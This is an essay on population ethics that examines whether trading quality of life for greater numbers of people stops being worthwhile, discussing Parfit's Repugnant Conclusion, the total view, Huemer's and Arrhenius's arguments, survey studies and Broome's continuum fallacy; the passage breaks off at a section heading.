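# Trading quality of life for number of people: is there a point where the trade stops being worthwhile?

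## What is being traded, and what would a stopping point be?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares possible worlds with different numbers of people. Its best-known problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared two worlds. In one, ten billion or more people all have a very high quality of life. In the other, the population is enormously larger, but every life is barely worth living. Most people judge the smaller world to be better, however large the other becomes. They reject what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

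The claim is hard to dismiss because it seems to follow from a series of trades that each look good. If we replace a population of excellent lives with one many times its size, whose members are each very slightly worse off, the world seems to have improved. Repeating the trade with each new population seems to lead from the small world to the huge one. Anyone who accepts the trade but rejects where it leads needs to explain why.

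### What the trade compares

A welfare level is a number that represents how good a whole life is for the person living it, so someone at level 60 has a better life than someone at level 40. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below zero are worse than nothing. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) follows the usual convention of putting an excellent life at 100 or more and a life barely worth living at 1 or less.

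The choice of zero point can change which population has the larger total welfare. Ten people at 5 each have a larger total than one person at 40, 50 against 40. If the zero point moves up by four units, the same lives are at 1 and 36, and the single person has the larger total, 36 against 10. Greaves notes more generally in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, that adding up welfare across populations of different sizes makes sense only relative to a choice of zero.

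Parfit originally pictured the lives in the huge world as drab, with nothing bad in them and very little good, perhaps only muzak and potatoes. It is easy to mistake them for lives of misery or extreme poverty. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) came to think his original picture too simple. People like us might make a fairly good life out of very little, as some political prisoners did in solitary confinement, while others would find the same conditions worse than nothing. He suggested imagining creatures with much simpler minds, whose slight pleasures are like those of cows munching grass.

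A life can be at level 1 in other ways. Hedden, in *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, collects several from the literature: lives that are splendid but very short, "roller-coaster" lives whose highs only just outweigh their lows, lives that begin wonderfully and end in almost enough suffering to cancel the beginning, and otherwise excellent lives with constant background pain. These lives are all at the same level, but they do not all provoke the same reaction. Parfit found the Repugnant Conclusion significantly less repugnant when the lives were merely brief.

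In this debate, "better than" ranks whole populations and does not mean "better for somebody". A population includes everyone who ever lives, not just the people alive at one date. A world where a thousand people live at level 50 is better, in this sense, than one where the same thousand live at level 40. As Greaves explains, theorists hold other values fixed, so the worlds do not differ in, say, how far people get what they deserve.

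The ranking also doesn't depend on how many people could be fed or housed. The example stipulates how many people there are and how well off they are, and the question is which world is better. A reader of the Uehiro Centre's *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, objected that a lifeboat that holds 99 people sinks under the hundredth. Planets no doubt have limits too, but as the reply under the post pointed out, if crowding pushed everyone's life down to zero, the result would not be the population that the Repugnant Conclusion is about.

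The dispute depends heavily on three assumptions about this ranking. The first, transitivity, means that whenever one population is better than another, it is also better than anything the other is better than. "Taller than" is transitive, but "friend of", Parfit's contrasting example, is not, since Tom's friend Dick may have a friend Harry whom Tom has never met.

Completeness means that for any two populations, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. Someone denies completeness for careers if they think that neither a doctor's life nor a writer's would be better for them, and that the two are not equally good either.

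Separability means that how two populations compare does not depend on people who exist in both and are equally well off in each. Nebel gives the example of people on distant planets. If nothing we do here affects them, we can ignore them when we compare two futures for the Earth. The average view, which ranks populations by average welfare, violates separability. On that view, adding people at welfare level 60 here may be an improvement if the people on the distant planet live at 50, but not if they live at 90.

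### The trading principle

The trading principle is the claim that for any population, some larger population whose members are each slightly worse off would be better. In the blog post *My Current Solution to the Repugnant Conclusion* (July 2025), Dagher gives a version with exact figures, in which any population of *n* people at welfare level *l* is worse than one of 4*n* people at level 0.999999*l*. For example, a population of 100,000 people at level 100 would be worse than one of 400,000 people at level 99.9999, a difference in welfare that none of them would be likely to notice.

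Each trade multiplies the level by the same fraction, so enough trades bring it as close to zero as one likes. Bringing everyone from level 100 down to level 1 takes about 4.6 million of Dagher's trades, and the size of the resulting population has about 2.8 million digits. If each trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last population is better than the first. Philosophers call this the sequence, spectrum or continuum argument.

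Dagher sees only three possible responses, which are to reject the trading principle, reject transitivity, or accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Dagher calls rejecting transitivity "insane" and accepting the conclusion "gross", and chooses to reject the trading principle while admitting that this is weird too. On this view, the early trades may well be improvements, but somewhere in the middle things stop getting better. Dagher's second choice is to accept the conclusion, which is also the position of those who think our intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable.

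The exact figures can vary. The Uehiro Centre's post had set out the same three options using populations that grow a hundredfold while keeping 99.9% of their welfare. But the fraction of welfare kept must stay the same from one trade to the next. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that if the acceptable loss may shrink as the chain goes on, the chain need never reach lives barely worth living.

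Some people refuse even the first trade because they see no value in adding happy people to the world. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "neutral about making happy people". Broome observes that if this is right, no gain in numbers ever makes up for any loss of welfare.

### The standard sequence and the total view

Hedden uses a coarser sequence that is easier to work with. It begins with ten billion people living excellent lives. Each later population is ten times as large as the one before, with a welfare level 95% as high. If the first population's welfare level is 100, the figures are as follows.

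| Steps taken | People | Welfare level | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^10 | 100 | 10^12 |
| 1 | 10^11 | 95 | 9.5 × 10^12 |
| 2 | 10^12 | 90.25 | 9.0 × 10^13 |
| 14 | 10^24 | 48.8 | 4.9 × 10^25 |
| 45 | 10^55 | 9.9 | 9.9 × 10^55 |
| 90 | 10^100 | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10^99 |

If each step lowers quality of life by 5% and multiplies the number of people by ten, ninety steps lead from excellent lives to lives just under level 1. A 5% fall is not tiny, so someone might reject the first step here and still accept Dagher's first step. But to most people, the tenfold gain in numbers makes the early steps seem worthwhile.

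On the total view, one population is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare, shown in the last column, is greater. When everyone is equally well off, this sum is the number of people times their level of welfare, so each step in the standard sequence multiplies it by 10 × 0.95, or 9.5. The multiplier is the same at the top of the sequence, where the lives are magnificent, and at the bottom, where they barely count as good, so on the total view the trade is always worthwhile.

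If everyone's level falls from *w* to *v*, both above zero, the sum rises if and only if the population grows by a factor of more than *w*/*v*. A 5% fall therefore requires growth of more than about 5.3%, and in the standard sequence the population grows by 900%. Dagher's trade requires growth of about 0.0001%, and the population grows by 300%.

The rule also allows a direct jump from level 100 to level 1 if the population grows more than a hundredfold. On the total view, then, ten billion people at level 100 are worse than any population of more than a trillion at level 1. The increase required depends on the ratio between the two levels, so a one-unit loss requires a larger percentage increase at lower levels. A fall from 100 to 99 requires just over 1% more people, while a fall from 2 to 1 requires more than twice as many. A large enough population can make up for a fall to any level above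 zero, but not for a fall to zero.

Parfit compared welfare to milk. A vast heap of bottles holding one drop each could contain more milk than a smaller number of full ones. The comparison relies on welfare adding up as milk does, so that enough small amounts always exceed any large amount. Nearly everyone who writes about the total view measures welfare with ordinary numbers, which have this property. Nebel keeps the total view but drops the assumption that welfare adds up this way.

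### Four kinds of threshold

People who think the trade stops being worthwhile at some point may mean quite different things, and a person can accept one of them without the others.

A stopping point is the first population in a particular sequence whose successor is not better than it. The successor may be worse, equally good or, if completeness fails, neither. A sequence can have a stopping point simply because the population grows too slowly. If the level falls by 5% at each step while the population grows by only 4%, the first population is a stopping point even on the total view, because 4% is below the break-even rate, but it would not be one if enough people were added.

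An uncompensable loss is a fall in everyone's welfare that no increase in numbers can make up for. Opponents of the trading principle need such losses, because otherwise a defender could repair any failed step by enlarging the next population. Dagher accepts them, and at one point describes a population, K, from which even the smallest reduction in welfare would be uncompensable. Dagher then retreats to the weaker claim that, for each size of loss, there is some point in the sequence at which a loss of that size is uncompensable. A reader commenting under a reposted copy of the essay points out that, on the weaker claim, losses of different sizes can become uncompensable at different populations, so there need be no K from which every loss is uncompensable.

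That could happen if there is a ceiling on what numbers can contribute. Parfit describes views on which extra good lives always add something, but less and less, in the way that a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never passes one. Suppose a population's value is its welfare level multiplied by the contribution of its numbers, and its numbers already contribute 99% of the most they ever could. Adding people can then raise its value by only about 1%. A 5% loss of welfare is uncompensable, because making up for it would take a 5.3% gain, but a loss of half a per cent can be compensated. In larger populations, which are closer to the ceiling, even smaller losses are uncompensable, but no population reaches the ceiling, so a small enough loss can always be compensated. Dagher proposes a related limit, on how good any number of lives barely worth living can be.

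There might also be a level of welfare at which lives change in value. The usual version sets a critical level above zero and holds that lives between zero and that level, though worth living for those who live them, add nothing to the world or even make it worse. If the critical level is 20 and each life counts by how far it is above or below 20, the standard sequence improves for 31 steps, reaching 10^41 people at level 20.4. The next population has ten times as many people at 19.4, and each of those lives has negative value.

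A ceiling involves no such level. Every life worth living still adds something, but the trade fails because so many people already exist, not because their lives have dropped into a new category. Broome similarly argues that, for uncompensable losses in general, the limit to how far welfare can fall may depend on the starting population, so it need not mark a special place on the welfare scale.

The trade stops being worthwhile at a turning point, where value stops rising. "Inflection point" is a loose name for this, because in mathematics an inflection point is where a curve changes the way it bends, which can happen while the curve is still climbing. Hedden suggests drawing a graph with the populations in order along the bottom and their value up the side. The line always climbs on the total view, while on the average view it always falls, so the first population is the best. Critical levels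 and ceilings can both produce a line that rises to a single peak and then has a long decline.

Other philosophers think there is a cliff instead. As quality of life falls and the number of people grows, value rises for a while, then drops sharply at the step where lives lose something especially important. That step is the only bad trade, and every later one is worthwhile again, all the way down to lives barely worth living. But every population after the drop is still worse than the first.

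## Why think the trade is always worthwhile?

The first step of the standard sequence exchanges ten billion people at level 100 for a hundred billion at level 95. This is hard to refuse, because the people at 95 have excellent lives and there are ninety billion more of them. *Population Ethics*, an article in an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives a starker comparison, in which nearly everyone would rank our world of about eight billion people above a world with a single inhabitant whose welfare was slightly higher than our average. Even Parfit, who rejects the trading principle, agrees it is very implausible that a slight loss of quality always outweighs any gain in numbers.

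In *In Defence of Repugnance*, Huemer (2008) imagines that Jon and Mary have two children and are considering a third, who would have a good life but would leave the two of them slightly worse off. A friend advises that it would be better not to, which sounds reasonable. They have the child, Sally, anyway. Twenty years later, at a family dinner, the friend remarks that it would have been better had Sally never been born. This is the same judgement in the past tense, but now it sounds outrageous. Huemer trusts the later reaction and concludes that we undervalue people who do not exist yet. One could equally distrust the later reaction, since it is hard to be impartial about someone sitting across the table. But anyone who sides with Huemer already accepts that a new good life can make up for a small loss to others.

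Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, calls the trading principle Quantity. To derive the Repugnant Conclusion from it, Arrhenius also needs transitivity and the assumption that a finite number of slight differences connects any two welfare levels. A slight difference might be a minor pain or a life shorter by a minute or two.

Someone might accept the first few trades and doubt the rest. Parfit thinks we should suspect any argument that considers one small step at a time, because thinking that way leads us to overheat the atmosphere through acts that each have too little effect to seem wrong. The comparison is only partly apt, because gains in numbers add up along the sequence as well as losses of quality. The warning only helps someone who already thinks that the gains stop making up for the losses. Defenders of the trade also don't have to rely on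 how a single step looks, because they have arguments from other premises that the trade is always worthwhile.

### Adding people, then levelling

The best-known argument is Parfit's mere addition argument, from 1984. Suppose that ten billion people live at level 100. Now add another ten billion at level 80 on a distant planet. The added people have very good lives and nobody else is worse off, so this mixed world does not seem worse than the original. Next, consider a world where all twenty billion live at 92. It has higher total welfare, higher average welfare (92 against 90) and no inequality, so it seems better than the mixed world. If both judgments are right, twenty billion people at 92 are better than ten billion at 100. Repeating the two steps leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

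The argument's weak point is the phrase "not worse". The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* assumes completeness, there called full comparability. Without that assumption, the mixed world might not be better than the original, worse than it or equally good. In that case, a world better than the mixed world might not be better than the original.

Huemer closes this gap by making the original people better off as well. The three worlds are:

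- one million people at level 100
- the same million at 101, plus 99 million others at level 1
- all 100 million at level 3

Huemer argues that the second world is better than the first because everyone who would exist in either has a self-interested reason to prefer it. The original million gain a point each, and the others get lives worth living. Narveson's followers, who care only about people who exist either way, should agree, because those people gain. The third world is better than the second because it has higher total welfare (300 million against 200 million), a higher average and no inequality. By transitivity, a world of 100 million people at level 3 is better than a world of a million people at level 100.

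This argument gets from excellent lives to lives barely worth living in two comparisons, so objections to long chains or imperceptible differences don't apply to it. It also supports more than the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer observes that an argument of this form works even if the last world's total is only slightly larger than the first's, which points to the total view itself. If the premises are right, the trade never stops being worthwhile at any point in the standard sequence.

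### Parfit's later versions

Parfit gives a similar argument, which he calls the Up Down Argument. The first world has N people at level 100. The second has N people at level 200 and a million times as many at level 1. The third has as many people as the second, all at level 2. Parfit accepts that the second world is better than the first but denies that the third is better than the second, even though it has about twice the total welfare and perfect equality. The best lives have fallen from 200 to 2, and Parfit imagines a life at level 2 as having no art, science, deep love or achievement. He leaves open whether someone who could produce either the second or the third world should choose the third for the sake of the people in it, and so knowingly make things go worse.

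That answer depends on how far the best lives fall, so Parfit tries a version in which they hardly fall at all.

| | A | Raised A Plus | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N people | 100 | 101 | 99 |
| A million times as many others | do not exist | 95 | 99 |
| Sum of welfare | 100N | about 95 million × N | about 99 million × N |

Raised A Plus seems better than A, because the original N people rise from 100 to 101 and the others, at 95, have lives almost as good. B, where everyone is at 99, seems better than Raised A Plus, because N people lose two points each while a million times as many gain four. So B is better than A, which means that having a million times as many people at 99 is better than having N people at 100. This derives one instance of the trading principle from premises instead of assuming it, and we could run the same argument again at 99, then at 98, and so on down.

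Parfit rejects the premise that B is better than Raised A Plus. He holds that they are only "imprecisely equally good", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. He grants that this would not be plausible by itself, since the best lives lose only two points. But he thinks an argument fails if denying one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion, and he finds the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe than the denial of this premise.

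The denial is harder to defend than that suggests. Arrhenius points out that the best things in life may improve for the additional people as they rise from 95 to 99. B would then have more of the best things, both in total and on average, and it is unclear what B has lost that could offset its other advantages. He also credits the philosopher Jimmy Goodrich with the point that Parfit would have to show that this denial is not only more plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion but also the least implausible of all the ways to escape it.

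A similar problem faces anyone who believes in uncompensable losses. Suppose that for N people at level 50, no increase in numbers could make up for a fall to 49. Now raise the N people to 51 and add a million times as many at 45, then bring everyone to 49. If both changes are improvements, the larger population at 49 is better than the original N people at 50, so the loss has been more than compensated. Anyone who believes in such losses must therefore deny that one of the changes is an improvement. Someone who puts a critical level between 49 and 50 will deny that adding people at 45 while benefiting everyone else is an improvement. Parfit denies that taking two points from a few people to give four points to a million times as many is an improvement. Huemer sorts most of the rival theories by which of these two kinds of premise each must reject.

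### The impossibility theorems

Arrhenius has proved several theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can meet all of a short list of conditions that nearly everyone expects it to meet. One such condition is that if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the population with the higher welfare level is better. So any ranking that avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and anything worse must violate some condition that looks compelling.

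Rejecting Quantity, the condition about trading welfare for numbers, is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Arrhenius also derives it from Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion and transitivity. Dominance Addition is the principle that a population gets better if everyone in it gains and we add people with lives worth living. Inequality Aversion is the principle that, however many people are at the top, if enough people are at the bottom, it would be better for everyone to be at a given level in between.

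Despite its name, Inequality Aversion is a weak condition. It can hold even if a hundred people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10. Still, it can let small gains for many outweigh large losses for a few, and some people will object to that. Arrhenius therefore replaces it with Non-Elitism, which covers cases where one of the best-off people loses slightly, some number of the worst-off each gain at least as much, and all of them end up at the same level. Applying it to one person after another leads from Raised A Plus to B. Someone who accepts the other premises but rejects the Repugnant Conclusion therefore has to say, roughly, that at some point one well-off person's slight loss matters so much that larger gains for any number of worse-off people would not make the world better.

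Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears write in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* that the theorems appear to show that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, which would mean at least one of them is false. The proofs don't show which one. As *Population Ethics* explains, the total view satisfies every condition in the theorems except avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, so its defenders can easily answer that we should drop the belief that the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

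### One life and many

Huemer also gives an argument that doesn't involve inequality or levelling. Sue is enjoying a music video and a cucumber sandwich at once. Either alone would put her at level 10, and together they put her at 20 for five minutes. If neither pleasure affects the other, it seems just as good for her to have them in succession, at level 10 for ten minutes. It also seems just as good if Sue has only the video and Mary, who is relevantly like her, has the sandwich. So two people at level 10 are at least as good as one person at 20 for the same five minutes, even if Mary exists only in the world where she gets the sandwich. Here, doubling the number of people makes up for halving their welfare. Huemer sees nothing special about these figures, so a proportional increase in numbers should make up for a fall in welfare to any level above zero.

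Parfit would object to the argument before Mary appears in it. If more time always makes up for less intensity, then a long enough life with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops would be better for you than the best life an adult could live. Parfit thinks we should reject this, and many people will find this case an even more convincing counterexample than the Repugnant Conclusion, because it doesn't depend on any view about creating people.

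Huemer answers a related objection by saying that we can't grasp such long durations. He suggests shortening the wonderful experience to one second and asking whether it is still better than a thousand years of mild pleasure. He is right that it no longer seems better, but this doesn't settle Parfit's case, because someone can believe that a whole adult life is better than any amount of infant pleasure without believing the same of a single second.

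### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

If the arguments are this strong, perhaps the intuition against the conclusion is at fault. Huemer offers four explanations of how it might mislead us:

- **Self-interest.** We imagine living in each world and prefer the one where we would be happier, which leaves out everyone who exists only in the larger one.
- **Large numbers.** A billion years feels much like a million, and Huemer thinks our reactions follow the average welfare of an imagined world and barely register its size.
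- **Compounding.** Most people guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be less than a hundred feet thick. It would be about 18 million miles.
- **Misjudged lives.** When we picture a life near zero we can easily mistake a level of −1 for a level of 2, and a vast number of lives at −1 really would be terrible.

Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, suggests picturing the two worlds differently. In the small one, ten billion people live happily, use up the Earth's resources, and are the last humans. In the large one, humanity conserves the resources and continues for millions of years, with billions of billions of people living lives that are poor but worth living. Tännsjö thinks the preference for the small world may well go away when the two are described this way.

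Parfit accepts that people misjudge some things that involve large numbers, such as how much natural selection can achieve in millions of years. But he thinks this is not why we resist the conclusion. He argues that we don't need to picture the huge population to understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better. He is right about that, but it does less to show that the belief is true, because much of the belief's support comes from our reaction to the example, which Huemer distrusts.

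The distrust of intuitions about huge numbers applies to the defenders too. Nobody can picture the difference between 10^54 people and 10^55, so if we think the late steps of the standard sequence are improvements, we are extending a rule we learned from the early ones.

Ryberg and Tännsjö make the bolder proposal that lives barely worth living may be like ours. On this view, even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives that are only just worth living, once we subtract the boredom, illness and worry. Petersen imagines this view meeting resistance from privileged Scandinavians, who find the enormous population repugnant beside their own "very good lives". Huemer remarks drily that some people find the claim much more plausible than others do.

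Tännsjö imagines ten billion blue whales that feed contentedly for eighty years and accumulate 1,000 units of happiness each. The larger population consists of people like us, who are asleep for a third of their lives and anxious, lovelorn or bereaved for another third, and end up at +1. It isn't obvious that the whales' world is better, and Tännsjö concludes that the Repugnant Conclusion is not repugnant as such. But the Repugnant Conclusion covers every population of excellent lives, and Tännsjö acknowledges that a single small world that no larger one could beat would make it false. One example where the larger world seems fine doesn't rule out such a world.

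Arrhenius makes better use of such cases, in an argument he credits to the philosopher Tim Campbell. Many people find the conclusion easier to accept when the lives near zero are roller-coaster lives, but Arrhenius shows that accepting it there commits them to accepting it for drab lives too. Suppose that a vast population of roller-coaster lives at level 1 is better than ten billion excellent lives. An equally large population of drab lives at level 1.1 must be better than the roller-coaster population, since everyone in it is better off. So it is also better than the ten billion excellent lives. To resist, one would have to hold that no drab life near zero could be better than any roller-coaster life near zero, which is hard to believe.

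### The negative Repugnant Conclusion

Mulgan (2002), in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that raising the standard for a life worth living creates a problem at the other end of the scale. The total view also implies what Mulgan calls the reverse (or negative) Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people in excruciating agony, some much larger population whose lives are almost worth living would be worse. For example, ten billion people at −100 have a total of −10^12, and any more than a trillion people at −1 have a lower total.

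Suppose now that ordinary comfortable lives are at +1. Lives at −1 are then nearly as comfortable, with perhaps a few more bad weeks. On the total view, enough of these lives would be worse than ten billion lives of torture. The more pleasant the lives just above zero are, the more pleasant the ones just below are, and the harder this is to believe. Lowering the zero point makes the negative conclusion easier to accept, but it makes lives just above zero bleak, so the original conclusion becomes harder to accept. Mulgan concludes that adjusting the zero level cannot save the total view.

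The trading principle covers only lives above zero, so one could accept every trade among good lives and deny that numbers matter in the same way for bad ones. But this would be an awkward position, since most people are more confident that additional miserable lives keep making things worse than that additional happy lives keep making things better.

### What people say when asked

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants recruited online. Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which supports the addition premises above and goes against Narveson's neutrality. They also preferred populations with higher total welfare and populations with higher average welfare. They even favoured adding suffering people to an already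 miserable world when this raised the average. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for higher total welfare.

In an experiment with 356 participants after exclusions, Caviola and colleagues described a happiness scale from −100 to +100 and asked what share of a world's 1,000 people would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence. The average answer was 62% when happiness was extreme and suffering mild, and 82% when happiness was mild and suffering extreme. If we take "extreme" as 100 and "mild" as 1, the break-even shares on the total view are about 1% and 99%. The answers differed in the direction the total view implies, but by 20 percentage points rather than 98. Perhaps the participants reject simple addition, or perhaps they didn't take the scale literally. But the result is also what we would expect if Huemer is right that people are bad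 at weighing magnitudes.

None of this tests the trading principle, because nobody asked participants to compare a population with one ten times as large and 5% worse off, or to repeat the comparison at lower and lower levels of quality of life. The closest study that Caviola and colleagues review is by the economist Dean Spears, who in 2017 had people rank populations of "10 billion" and "many more" with bad, good or excellent lives. Only 46% ranked the larger population of excellent lives above the smaller one, and 35% did so for good lives, while 69% thought fewer bad lives better than more. But Spears did not specify how many "many more" was, and some participants' comments suggest that they were worried about overpopulation.

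If half of respondents see no improvement even when welfare stays the same, the first step of the standard sequence may be less obvious to the public than to philosophers. It is unclear from the survey whether those respondents think additional happy lives have no value or were imagining crowded cities. Summarising two evaluations commissioned by The Unjournal, a research-review project, Reinstein called the Caviola paper a strong start that needs follow-up. A useful follow-up would ask people to compare neighbouring populations at several points in a sequence and vary how fast the numbers grow.

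### The 2021 joint statement

In 2021, twenty-nine philosophers, economists and others, including Tännsjö, Greaves and Broome, published a short joint statement in *Utilitas*, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that other properties of a theory matter and may be decisive. They also agreed that we have no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because many plausible principles imply the conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion, and they had different reasons for agreeing. Some think it is true or distrust the intuition against it. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is well defined, or think that theories which disagree about enormous imaginary populations may agree about every choice we could actually face.

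The statement drew complaints in an online discussion among effective altruists. One critic objected that it was closer to a petition than a research paper, because it contained little argument and relied on the names attached to it. Nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally prominent people might have signed the opposite. Another critic thought it didn't explain what population ethicists should do instead. Spears, one of the signatories, replied that it takes a substantive position, and defenders pointed out that it collects existing arguments that people in the field had been slow to take into account. The critics are right that signatures are weak evidence about whether the trade ever stops being worthwhile. But the statement's central claim is modest, and anyone who thinks a theory fails if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion still has to answer the arguments the statement lists.

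Zuber and colleagues end with a remark from a 2017 paper by Parfit. He had come to regard some of his earlier reasoning as a mistake, because we cannot reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". This is in tension with his reply to the Raised A Plus argument, where he gives up a premise that he admits looks true, mainly because the conclusion is implausible.

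## Must a chain of small losses end at lives barely worth living?

Parfit rejected the trading principle because he found denying it less implausible than accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. But Broome argues that Parfit's version of the sequence argument fails even if the principle is true, because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Someone could accept transitivity, and accept that for every population of good lives there is a better one that is larger and slightly worse off, and still consistently deny the Repugnant Conclusion.

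A chain of small losses need not reach lives barely worth living, even if it never ends. If quality of life starts at 100 and falls by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each loss half the one before, the levels are 90, 85, 82.5, 81.25 and so on. The losses always add up to less than 20, so the level never falls to 80. Broome uses the name "Continuum Fallacy" for the assumption that an endless chain of losses must eventually reach any lower level.

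Shrinking losses add up to a limited total only if they shrink fast enough. If the losses are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5, 2 and so on (ten divided by the number of the step), the level falls below 1 after about 11,200 steps. A reader commenting under a repost of Dagher's essay notes that when the losses are percentages, the level stays above some positive floor exactly when the percentages add up to a finite total.

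### A curve that levels off

Broome considers only populations in which everyone is equally well off, so he can describe each population by its size, *n*, and its level of welfare, *w*. He assumes that a higher level is better when numbers are equal, that above some level extra people never make a population worse, and that below some level they never make it better. He needs only an ordering of lives from worse to better, not a zero point or a unit of welfare.

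We can compare other populations with a very good one, such as ten billion people at level 100. On a graph with number of people along the bottom and welfare up the side, a line that Broome calls the better boundary separates the populations better than this one from the rest. For each number of people, the line marks the welfare level they must exceed for their population to be better.

The boundary can't slope upwards among good lives, because extra people never make things worse there. It can't fall without limit, because no number of terrible lives is better than ten billion excellent ones. It could be flat, as on the average view, in which case no increase in numbers makes up for any loss in quality of life. It could fall past the level of lives barely worth living, in which case some number of those lives is better than the ten billion, as the Repugnant Conclusion implies. Or it could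 fall for a while and then level off above lives barely worth living, approaching a line it never reaches, called an asymptote.

Suppose, for example, that a population of *n* people is better than one of ten billion people at level 100 if and only if its level exceeds 50 + 50 × (ten billion / *n*).

| People | Level they must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10^10 | 100 |
| 2 × 10^10 | 75 |
| 10^11 | 55 |
| 10^12 | 50.5 |
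| 10^13 | 50.05 |

A population twice the size of the original ten billion is better if its people live above level 75, and one ten times the size is better if they live above 55. But the second term in the formula is always more than zero, so no population at level 50 or below is better than the original, however large it is.

The total view's boundary also levels off. On that view, *n* people are better than ten billion at level 100 if their level exceeds 100 × (ten billion / *n*), which approaches zero as *n* grows. Broome shows that any boundary that isn't flat must eventually become less steep, because a steady downward slope would reach lives so bad that adding more of them can't help. So anyone who objects to the example has to object to the level at which its boundary flattens, not to the flattening itself.

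The limit of 50 applies only to this starting population. For ten billion people at level 60, the boundary could flatten out at 30, and for ten billion at level 1, at 0.5. Very different rankings could produce the curve in the example, including one with a critical level of 50 and one with a ceiling on what numbers contribute. The ranking also need not have sudden jumps in value, meaning that if one population is better than another, it remains better after any small enough change to either. The ranking can be complete and perfectly precise too, although Parfit and several later philosophers thought that blocking the argument required imprecision, vagueness or incommensurability.

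Broome uses a mirror image of this curve to answer Mulgan's worry that whatever avoids the Repugnant Conclusion will lead to the negative version. Suppose that *n* people are worse than ten billion people at level −100 if and only if their level is below −50 − 50 × (ten billion / *n*). Then no number of people at −1 is worse than the ten billion in agony, which is consistent with the claim that no number of people at +1 is better than the ten billion in bliss. But these figures also imply that no number of people at −49 is worse than the ten billion in agony, even though lives at −49 are very bad. To make the view easier to accept, one would have to raise the lower asymptote, here −50, closer to zero.

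### For every population, or for every loss?

Broome gives the name Substitution to Parfit's premise that for any population of good lives, there is a better population at a lower level of wellbeing. Parfit wrote of "much larger" numbers and lives "slightly" less worth living, but Broome points out that these words add nothing. If some number of people at 60 is better than a population at 100, the same number at 99 is better still, and adding even more people at 99 doesn't make things worse. Substitution therefore guarantees that there is always another step down, but not how large the step is.

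To reach the Repugnant Conclusion, we need what Broome calls Sequential Substitution, the claim that some finite chain of populations leads from excellent lives to lives barely worth living, with each population better than the last. But if "better than" is transitive, this claim is equivalent to the Repugnant Conclusion, because the chain implies the conclusion and the conclusion is itself a one-step chain. So we need a reason to believe that such a chain exists, and can't simply assume it.

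The usual reason is that numbers can always make up for a slight loss of welfare. This could mean either of two things:

- **Shrinking losses:** for every population, there is some loss of welfare that enough extra people would make up for.
- **A fixed loss:** there is some loss of welfare such that, for every population, enough extra people would make up for it.

These two statements differ only in the order of "for every population" and "there is some loss". In the first, which is Substitution, the size of the loss can depend on the population, so the losses may shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and so on. In the second, the same loss must work for every population. If that loss is one point, ninety-nine steps lead from level 100 to level 1.

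Broome compares this to one of Zeno's paradoxes. Wherever an arrow is in its flight, it still has some distance to cover, so it seems it will never reach the target. That would follow if there were a fixed distance, say a millimetre, that the arrow always had left to cover. But the remaining distance depends on where the arrow is, and it shrinks to nothing.

The fixed-loss version does imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Dagher's trading principle is a fixed-loss version, since each trade takes a millionth of everyone's welfare. So Broome can't call Dagher's argument invalid and must deny its premise instead. The standard sequence also uses a fixed loss, 5% at each step, so anyone who accepts the boundary in the example has to reject at least one step.

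After thirteen steps, the standard sequence has reached 10^23 people at level 51.3. For that many people, the boundary is only a few trillionths of a point above 50, so they are better than the original ten billion. The next population is at 48.8. If some number of people at 48.8 were better than the 10^23 people at 51.3, by transitivity they would also be better than the ten billion at 100, but no number of people below 50 is. The fall from 51.3 to 48.8 is therefore an uncompensable loss, and even multiplying the population by a billion instead of by ten would not make up for it. A finer sequence would also cross the limit at some step, even if each loss were only a millionth.

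The chain may end before this step, because an earlier one may fail too. For example, if the boundary exists because extra people can add only a limited amount of value, the standard sequence can stop improving after only two steps.

The order of the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is some") also matters for people who reject the trade. To deny the fixed-loss premise, they must say that for each size of loss, there is some population for which no increase in numbers would make up for it. To deny Substitution, they must say that there is some population for which no increase in numbers would make up for any loss, however tiny. Dagher's population K is an example of the second kind, which is much stranger than the first.

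Dagher can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without K. For each size of loss, some population can block it, even if no single population blocks every size. Similarly, for every positive number there is a smaller one, but no positive number is smaller than all the others.

### Torture, hangnails and milliseconds

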